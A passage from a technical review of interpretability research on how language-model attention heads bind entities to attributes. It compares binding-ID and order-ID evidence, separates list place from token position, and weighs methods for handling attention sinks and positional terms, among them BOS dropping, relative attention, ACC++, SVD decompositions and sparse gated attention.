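| IDs in the keys | 2.08 | 1.20 |
| Both | −0.12 | 0.98 |

Gemma 2 9B behaved as predicted. The change of 2.66, which multiplies the ratio by about 14, disappeared when the keys changed too. In Llama 3.1-8B, only the keys had a clear effect. Oh and Demberg conclude that Llama models rely more on binding information in the keys.

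That can't be the whole explanation, because the model computes the keys of the boxes and objects before it reaches the question, so the keys can't depend on which box the question is about. If the same head attends to different boxes for different questions, the difference must come from the query. It seems more likely that the averages failed to capture how Llama's queries represent the ID. Oh and Demberg acknowledge that their method could miss information that is nonlinear or spread over several sets of directions.

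Lee and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of this same Llama model in the order-ID directions and found that they lined up. The two papers studied different tasks and probably different heads, so they don't contradict each other. But the only evidence for the query's side of the match in Llama is still a plot.

Oh and Demberg's results also call for caution in reading bindings from attention, because a head can evidently compare binding IDs at a token that has little influence on the answer. When they changed only the keys of the box letters, attention moved in both models (by 1.92 and 1.59), but the preference for one answer over the other hardly changed. Changing only the keys of the objects affected both attention and the preference.

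The keys may also be out of date. Oh and Demberg found that the models didn't rewrite all the bindings after the swap. The sock kept the binding ID it had received in box S, and the model redirected the lookup for box R to that ID when it processed the question. A researcher who read the bindings from the sock's key would find the arrangement from before the swap.

### Place in the list or position in the text?

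In Lee and colleagues' template, the second box is at nearly the same token position and distance from the question in every prompt. The order-ID directions could represent either of these instead of the box's place in the list, and swapping coordinates in those directions swaps all three. Lee and colleagues' formulas also leave out RoPE, which adds to the uncertainty.

Oh and Demberg have the same problem with their binding IDs. They varied the names and objects at random but kept the template fixed, so the average key for each ID also contains whatever the model represents about position.

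Adding random amounts of filler text isn't enough to separate a box's place in the list from its token position. Suppose a list has nine clauses of six tokens each, and we insert between 0 and 100 tokens of filler before each clause. The second box can be almost anywhere from position 12 to position 212, but later boxes still tend to come later in the text, and the correlation between place and position is about 0.91. To separate the two, we need boxes with different places at the same position, or the same place at very different positions.

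Feng and Steinhardt used RoPE to move tokens without changing the text. They gradually shifted the rotations of the two people until they had exchanged positions, and did the same with the two countries. The answers hardly changed, though they should have switched if position had determined the binding. The only visible effect was that moving a country later made it somewhat more likely as an answer, whoever lived there. Feng and Steinhardt call this a position-dependent bias, and we would expect it from heads with a positional kernel.

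This experiment shows that the model doesn't use the offset between tokens to look up a binding. But the model created the tags before anything moved, and might have based them on the original positions.

Dai and colleagues (2024) tested whether the order-ID direction encodes absolute position. They put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, which moves every box by the same amount. The direction had almost no correlation with the length of the filler. This rules out a simple code for absolute position, but not one for distance from the start of the list.

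Their other test is more convincing. They repeated a fixed clause, such as "the PC is in Box Z", at the start of the list. If the clause appears twice, the third clause contains the second distinct box. If it appears once and another box follows, the third clause contains the third distinct box. The boxes in the third clause have the same text position and clause number in both cases, but the vectors were still arranged by each box's order among the distinct boxes. The model must therefore be keeping track of distinct boxes and not just of clauses.

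Gur-Arieh and colleagues put up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, for a total of about 10,000 tokens. The lexical route weakened, and the positional route gained slightly but became less precise, especially in the first half of the list. Confusion between groups increased, whereas spreading them out should have reduced it if the model confused groups that were within a certain number of tokens of each other.

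In another test, the researchers padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-group prompt. The balance between the routes changed little, so it depended mainly on the number of groups rather than the length of the text. Both results favour place in the list over token position. The evidence would be stronger if the two prompts in each pair had different amounts of filler. With equal amounts, the sixth group is at roughly the same token position in both prompts, so a code for either list place or token position would lead the model to the same group.

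*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used texts that give several facts about each person, such as where they were born and where they live now. In Llama 3 8B, the vectors for the places formed a grid, with one direction for the person's position in the order and another for the relation's position. Moving a vector across the grid changed which fact the model retrieved.

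Counting tokens would not produce such a grid. With three facts per person, the last fact about the first person comes just before the first fact about the second, but these facts are far apart on the grid. The texts also included several templates and paraphrases, which makes a fixed token position less useful to the model.

There is fairly good evidence that models have a code for place in a list that isn't simply token position, but most of it comes from residual-stream vectors and answers, not attention scores. The most direct way to connect this evidence to attention scores would be to compute Lee and colleagues' order-ID directions on prompts with the repeated clause. If the directions stayed the same and still moved attention, the heads would be matching places in the list.

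Such a match would be positional in the sense that an order-ID encodes where an item is, but a head that matched order-IDs would count as symbolic under Urrutia and colleagues' definition of positional and symbolic behaviour. The model stores the order-ID in the residual stream, and the head compares it in the same way as any other feature. Their definition involves swapping the vectors that enter the head, and an order-ID moves with the vector that contains it.

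This may explain why two results from Gemma 2 2B appear to conflict. When the question is about the first entity in a long list, Urrutia and colleagues find mostly symbolic behaviour, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues find that the model relies mainly on the positional route. Both can be right if the heads retrieve the first entity by matching its order-ID.

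## Can position and sinks be removed without losing what matters?

For a head that reads the box prompt, we might want to know which box it prefers and how much it copies from that box. In the made-up head with five tokens, BOS scored 6, the previous token 4, the correct box 3 and the two wrong boxes 0 each. Here is the head's attention after three simple corrections.

| | BOS | Previous token | Correct box | Each wrong box |
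|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 84% | 11% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Average query and key subtracted | 4.2% | 4.2% | 83% | 4.2% |
| BOS dropped | – | 71% | 26% | 1.3% |
| BOS reset to an even share | 20% | 57% | 21% | 1.0% |

### Subtracting averages and dropping BOS

If we subtract the average query from each query and the average key from each key, only the content term remains:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\tilde q_t^\top R_\Delta\, \tilde k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

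The correct box then gets 83% of the attention, about twenty times its real share. This correction is therefore useful for finding what the head matches but misleading about what it copies. It also removes key-only terms that help choose an answer, such as the "correct answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Subtracting an average on one side only has a different effect. If we subtract only the average key, the key-only term survives and BOS gets 95% of the attention. If we subtract only the average query, both the kernel and the key-only term disappear, but the query's distance preference survives. (That preference is zero in our example, so the result is the same as subtracting both.)

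Dropping BOS leaves the scores alone and rescales the remaining attention weights $a_j$ to sum to one:

$$a'_j = \frac{a_j}{1 - a_{\text{BOS}}}$$

This gives the same weights as a softmax that never included BOS. It removes BOS's entire contribution, including any part of its score that depends on the query. The positional kernel stays in place, so the previous token still gets far more attention than the correct box, but it is now easy to see that the correct box gets 20 times as much attention as the wrong ones.

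We can no longer tell from the corrected weights whether the head is doing anything. If BOS scored 20 instead of 6, the correct box would get 0.000004% of the attention and the head would in effect be switched off, but the corrected weights would still be 71%, 26% and 1.3%. Reporting the weight on BOS next to the corrected weights solves this, because together they contain all the information in the original weights.

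*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses a milder version. It turns a model's attention into weights for the tokens of a response, and resets the first $K$ tokens of a response of $n$ tokens to the average weight, $1/n$. The other tokens share what is left:

$$a'_j = a_j\,\frac{1 - K/n}{\sum_{i>K} a_i}$$

The last row of the table shows this with $K=1$. The reset suits that paper's purpose, because the opening words of a response are usually unimportant stock phrases. But it doesn't describe a head accurately, because it replaces the actual 84% with an arbitrary 20%.

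Both versions require us to know where the sink is. Llama models can have one sink at BOS and another at the first position when BOS is not the first token. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found other tokens that draw attention from many tokens and probably act as additional sinks. Dropping one column would leave any other sinks in place.

### Comparing a token with its competitors

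We could instead keep every term and measure how much each one helps a token compete for attention. Gabriel Franco and Mark Crovella of Boston University developed a method of this kind in several steps. The original version, by Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, applies a singular value decomposition to a head's QK matrix. The score becomes

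$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\cdot\text{score} = \sum_k (x_t \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

Each $u_k$ is a direction on the query side, $v_k$ is the matching direction on the key side, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pair. A head in the smallest GPT-2 has only 64 such pairs, and we can compute them directly from the weights without training a dictionary.

Franco and Crovella used indirect object identification as their test case. In this task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For each score, they set aside the largest group of terms that added up to zero or less, treating it as noise. Usually 20 terms or fewer remained, and often just two or three. They call this sparse attention decomposition. This sparsity also appeared in 256 ordinary texts, so it isn't limited to indirect object identification.

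This version excluded sinks. Franco and Crovella traced a head only when it gave more than half its attention to a single token other than the first, so they would not have traced our five-token head. They also acknowledged that large negative terms, which their tracing ignored, seemed to help determine when a head does not attend.

Explaining a raw score also leaves out how other tokens' scores affect the attention a token gets. In the made-up head from earlier, the BOS token got the most attention with a score of zero, and the matching token got 26% with a score of only −1.

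Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore replaced the raw score with relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of its $m-1$ competitors:

$$r_j = s_j - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i \neq j} s_i$$

The matching token's relative attention is 4.8, and almost all of it comes from the token's content term of 5. The −6 that it shares with 28 others nearly cancels. For BOS, the same −6 becomes a contribution of +6, so the sink is visible too.

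Relative attention removes only what is constant across a query's scores. It equals the amount by which a token's score exceeds the query's mean score, multiplied by $m/(m-1)$. Position and sinks remain, and whatever they add to one token's score lowers the relative attention of every other token. In the five-token example, the correct box has a relative attention of 0.5, the sum of 3 from content, −1.5 from the sink on BOS and −1 from the kernel on the previous token.

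Because relative attention is linear, we can divide it among terms exactly. It is positive for any token that gets more than an even share of attention, but it can also be positive for a token that gets less. The correct box has a relative attention of 0.5, even though its 4.2% of the attention is well below an even share of 20%. Irrelevant tokens also distort the measure, because every competitor counts equally. If we again add 95 tokens that score zero, the box's relative attention rises from 0.5 to 2.9, although its share of the attention falls slightly.

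The latest version, called ACC++, avoids this by working with the softmax. It comes from Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They use a technique called integrated gradients, which scales all the scores up from zero to their real values and adds up how much each term moves the attention weight along the way. If term $i$ contributes $C_{ij}$ to the score of token $j$, its effect on the weight of token $s$ is

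$$\text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(\tau)\left(C_{is} - \sum_j C_{ij}\, p_j(\tau)\right) d\tau$$

where $p_j(\tau)$ is the attention on token $j$ when the scores are at a fraction $\tau$ of their full size. For the correct box, this gives +33 percentage points for the content term, −38 for the sink and −11 for the kernel. These add up to −16, which is the drop from an even share of 20% to the real 4.2%. Of the measures so far, this is the only one that shows both that the head matched the box and that the match had little effect on what it copied.

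ACC++ then removes the terms with the largest effects, one after another, until the attention weight falls below a threshold of between 1.5 and 2.5 times an even share. With five tokens, that is 30% to 50%, so ACC++ would explain our head's attention to BOS but not to the box. On the Mary-and-John task in Gemma 2 2B, the resulting diagrams averaged 215 connections between components, compared with 7,086 using relative attention and broader candidate signals.

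### Keeping one QK matrix when there are biases and rotations

A singular value decomposition applies to a single matrix. Biases add terms that don't fit into the QK matrix, and RoPE in effect gives the head a different matrix at each offset. In 2024, Franco and Crovella handled GPT-2's biases by giving every vector an extra entry equal to 1. For models with RoPE, they later used a separate matrix for each offset.

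Franco and colleagues instead move both complications into the inputs. Let $W_Q^{+}$ be the pseudoinverse of $W_Q$, which turns a query back into a residual-stream vector that would produce it, and let $R_t$ be the rotation at position $t$. Then define

$$\hat x_t = W_Q^{+} R_t\,(W_Q x_t + b_Q), \qquad \hat x_s = W_K^{+} R_s\,(W_K x_s + b_K)$$

Multiplying $\hat x_t$ by $W_Q$ gives the rotated query with its bias, and the key side works the same way. The score is therefore

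$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\cdot\text{score} = \hat x_t^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, \hat x_s$$

with the same matrix at every position. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*, a post about the method, describes this geometrically as shifting the token's vector for the bias and rotating it for RoPE before projecting it into the head.

Inverting $W_Q$ and $W_K$ could magnify rounding errors if these matrices stretched some directions far more than others. In GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest was always below 1,000 and usually much lower, so inverting the matrices is safe.

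This folding removes nothing, so our five tokens would still score 6, 4, 3, 0 and 0. It makes the decomposition possible in more models, but it also mixes position into the vectors that the matrix compares, which can make a positional preference harder to recognise.

In the earlier RoPE example, two entries rotate by 30 degrees per token, and the query and key are parallel before rotation. At offset 1, their dot product is always 0.87. Suppose the head's two singular directions line up with the two entries.

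| Query position | Key position | From direction 1 | From direction 2 | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The head does the same thing in both rows, but a different direction would appear in the list of its largest terms each time. The effect should be smaller in slowly rotating pairs, and the method may still work despite it. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* added RoPE to a toy model and found that singular directions could still align with features, including features whose effect depended on position.

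### When scores decompose sparsely

The same study explains why so few terms might be enough. In its toy model, a small network learns to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, while an attention head learns to attend when any of four chosen pairs of features is present. In each pair, one feature is in the query token and the other is in the key token. Although the training objective doesn't involve singular vectors, the chosen features had lined up with the head's singular vectors by the end of training, starting with the pair that mattered most for attention.

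The researchers measured sparsity by applying a standard formula to the contributions $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of the singular directions to relative attention:

$$S = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |v_i|\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i^2}$$

$S$ is 1 when all the contributions have the same size and $1/n$ when only one is nonzero. When an input contained one of the chosen pairs, a single direction came to supply most of the relative attention. The contributions were less concentrated with two pairs present, and stayed much more spread out with none. So a sparse decomposition suggests that the head has detected something it was trained to detect. The top terms for an arbitrary pair of tokens may not reflect any such detection.

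Pythia-160M, a language model whose developers saved copies throughout training, showed a similar trend. In heads known to take part in the Mary-and-John task, $S$ fell during training, and by the end one to four singular directions were typically enough to account for a token's relative attention. The decline disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so the sparsity wasn't due to a few large singular values. Some of the largest contributions came from directions with the smallest singular values.

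Sparsity doesn't separate content from position, though, so a sparser head isn't necessarily more meaningful. In the 2024 study, a positional GPT-2 head, which attends to the previous token, relied mainly on one singular direction. A content-based head, which finds duplicates of the current token, used many, presumably because it has to compare whole words.

Sinks can be sparse too. In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster about the 2025 work, Franco and Crovella report a class of "control signals" responsible for attention sinks. These signals are on the key side in GPT-2 and on the query side in Gemma 2 2B. Some of their singular directions are nearly identical across heads. The decomposition can therefore isolate a sink that hasn't been removed beforehand, but someone still has to recognise it as a sink.

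### When position is the answer

Some of what varies with position is what we want to find. ACC++ found an example in GPT-2 using the sentence "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads write the same signal onto "Kelly", which a language model automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". A later head matches this signal and copies the name. When the right answer is the first of the two names, the later head receives different signals. The language model's labels are only suggestive, but a code for "second item" is close to an order-ID.

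*Talking Heads* (2024) found a more clearly causal case in the same task. One- and two-dimensional signals that contain no information about the names determine which name a head avoids. Changing these signals controlled whether the head avoided the first name or the second. If we discarded them because they reflect position, we would lose the explanation of the answer.

Suppose that in our box prompt, the correct box leads the wrong ones by 3, with 2 from matching order-IDs and 1 from matching jam with jam. If every prompt follows the same template, a correction that subtracts a separate average at each position removes the order-ID from the key's deviation.

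The match stays in the score but moves into the third term, the product of the query's deviation and the average key, where it looks like a preference for a certain position when the question is about jam. If we then delete everything that depends on position, the correct box's lead falls from 3 to 1, and its share of the attention among the three boxes falls from 91% to 58%. If the head had relied on order-IDs alone, all three boxes would tie after this deletion.

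Varied prompts reduce this risk. Another safeguard is to keep the third term and check whether it changes with the question, since a previous-token kernel would not.

### Training a model to attend less

All the corrections so far leave the model as it is. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model so that there is less attention to explain. They add a gate between each querying token and each token it could attend to. The gate is either open or closed, at random, with a probability that depends on the same query and key as the score:

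$$g_{ts} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\text{sigmoid}(q_t \cdot k_s)\big), \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_s g_{ts}\, a_{ts}\, v_s$$

Further training then minimises the expected number of open gates, provided that the model's prediction loss stays below a target.

In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the gates stayed open, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with 3.48 before. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% stayed open, with a target loss of 2.29 compared with 2.25. The GPT-2 experiment used 64-token texts, so a head had at most about one open gate for every seven queries and copied nothing for most queries. A method that keeps only the highest-scoring token for each query would always copy something.

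A head that can close its gates needs a sink less, but the gates don't remove a sink from the scores. They act after the softmax, and the remaining weights aren't rescaled. If training closed every gate in our example except the one on the correct box and changed nothing else, the head would copy 4.2% of that box's value vector, while BOS would still receive 84% of the attention and contribute nothing. In practice, training can also change the scores. Adding a constant to all of a query's scores still leaves the softmax weights unchanged, but it can now change the head's output, because a higher dot product makes a gate more likely to open.

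The new models are much easier to study. On a task that involves copying a string of letters, 9 heads explained 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right letter, compared with 61 in the original model. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. The keys in those five heads depended mainly on features for "opposite" and "large".

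However, we can't tell from the smaller number of connections whether a head uses position or content. In the copying task, the remaining heads attended a fixed distance back. But the prompt repeats one string, so the matching letter is always the same distance away, and a head that matched letters would produce the same pattern as one that counted positions.

An explanation of the gated model may also fail to apply to the original. The gated model predicts text nearly as well, but it evidently uses different mechanisms, since it needs only a fraction of the heads. It may therefore bind jam to box Z in a different way, which matters if the aim is to learn how the original does it.

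### Giving position and sinks their own terms

A good argument for keeping position and sinks is that they are part of what the head computes, so a decomposition should describe them. Cancedda's results support this for sinks. Pretrained models kept a low prediction loss after losing sizeable parts of the information in their token vectors, as long as the attention sinks were preserved. Leaving a sink out of a table does no harm, but the model often depends on it.

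A decomposition with explicit terms might look like this:

$$\text{score}(t,s) \approx \kappa(t-s) + m(s) + \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\, a_i(t)\, b_j(s)$$

Here $\kappa$ is one curve over offsets for each head, $m(s)$ depends only on the key, and the sum covers a few query-key feature pairs. Three numbers reproduce every score in the five-token example: 4 for $\kappa$ at the previous token, 6 for $m$ at BOS, and 3 for one feature pair. From them we can see that the head prefers the correct box but gives it only 4.2% of its attention.

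Explicit terms should also help when researchers train a dictionary on attention weights, because the sink would otherwise dominate the loss. If $\kappa$ and $m$ already account for the previous token and BOS, the match is the largest component left for the dictionary to learn.

The formula has no term for a query that attends more to keys at a certain distance. It also assumes that a feature pair contributes equally at every offset, which RoPE doesn't guarantee. Letting each $w_{ij}$ vary with the offset would fix this, but the pairs could then absorb the kernel again. A flexible $m(s)$ could also absorb useful content, such as the record of which answer is correct, so it would need labels of its own.

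Nobody seems to have fitted such a decomposition to a language model by learning a kernel, a sink and sparse feature pairs together, though several studies have parts of it. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* has separate terms for words and positions, but only in GPT-2's first layer, and it doesn't break the word term into features. Kamath and colleagues have feature pairs and bias terms but leave out position. Bushnaq and colleagues come closest. Their method found an always-active pair for recent tokens alongside selective pairs such as "is" with "it". They didn't reserve any terms for position, so this is some evidence that a few dense terms alongside many sparse ones are a natural description.

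### Testing a corrected decomposition

Subtracting a term from the scores and watching the attention change is a weaker test than it seems. If the terms add up exactly to the score, the attention must change as calculated, even if we have labelled them badly. Similarly, ACC++ selects signals whose removal pushes an attention weight below the threshold, so this effect isn't independent evidence.

We can test the labels by changing the text. If we ask about the hat instead of the jam, the content term should move to the other box, while the kernel and the sink should stay the same. If we insert filler between the list and the question, the kernel should still favour the same offsets, and the content term should stay with the same box.

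The decomposition should also show no match when the prompt contains none. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a query part that responds strongly to verbs such as "is" but has no causal importance on some of them. They explain that it can affect attention only if a matching key part is active earlier in the text. A prompt without the matching key part is therefore a good control, and so is a question about an object that isn't in any box.

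Finally, the terms should predict what the model does. Franco and Crovella (2024) removed individual signals that one head sends to another, and in separate runs doubled them. Removing a signal usually made GPT-2 worse at choosing "Mary" over "John", and doubling it made the model better. As a control, they made the same changes along an equal number of singular directions that the head wasn't using. The changes were tiny, with a cosine similarity generally above 0.999 between the vectors before and after, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

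For one head, however, removing certain signals lowered the attention score as expected but improved the model's performance, so a test of a binding should measure both attention and the model's answers. For the box prompt, removing the content term should make the model less likely to answer Z, removing the previous-token kernel should not change which box the model chooses, and removing the sink should change how much the head copies more than which box it favors.
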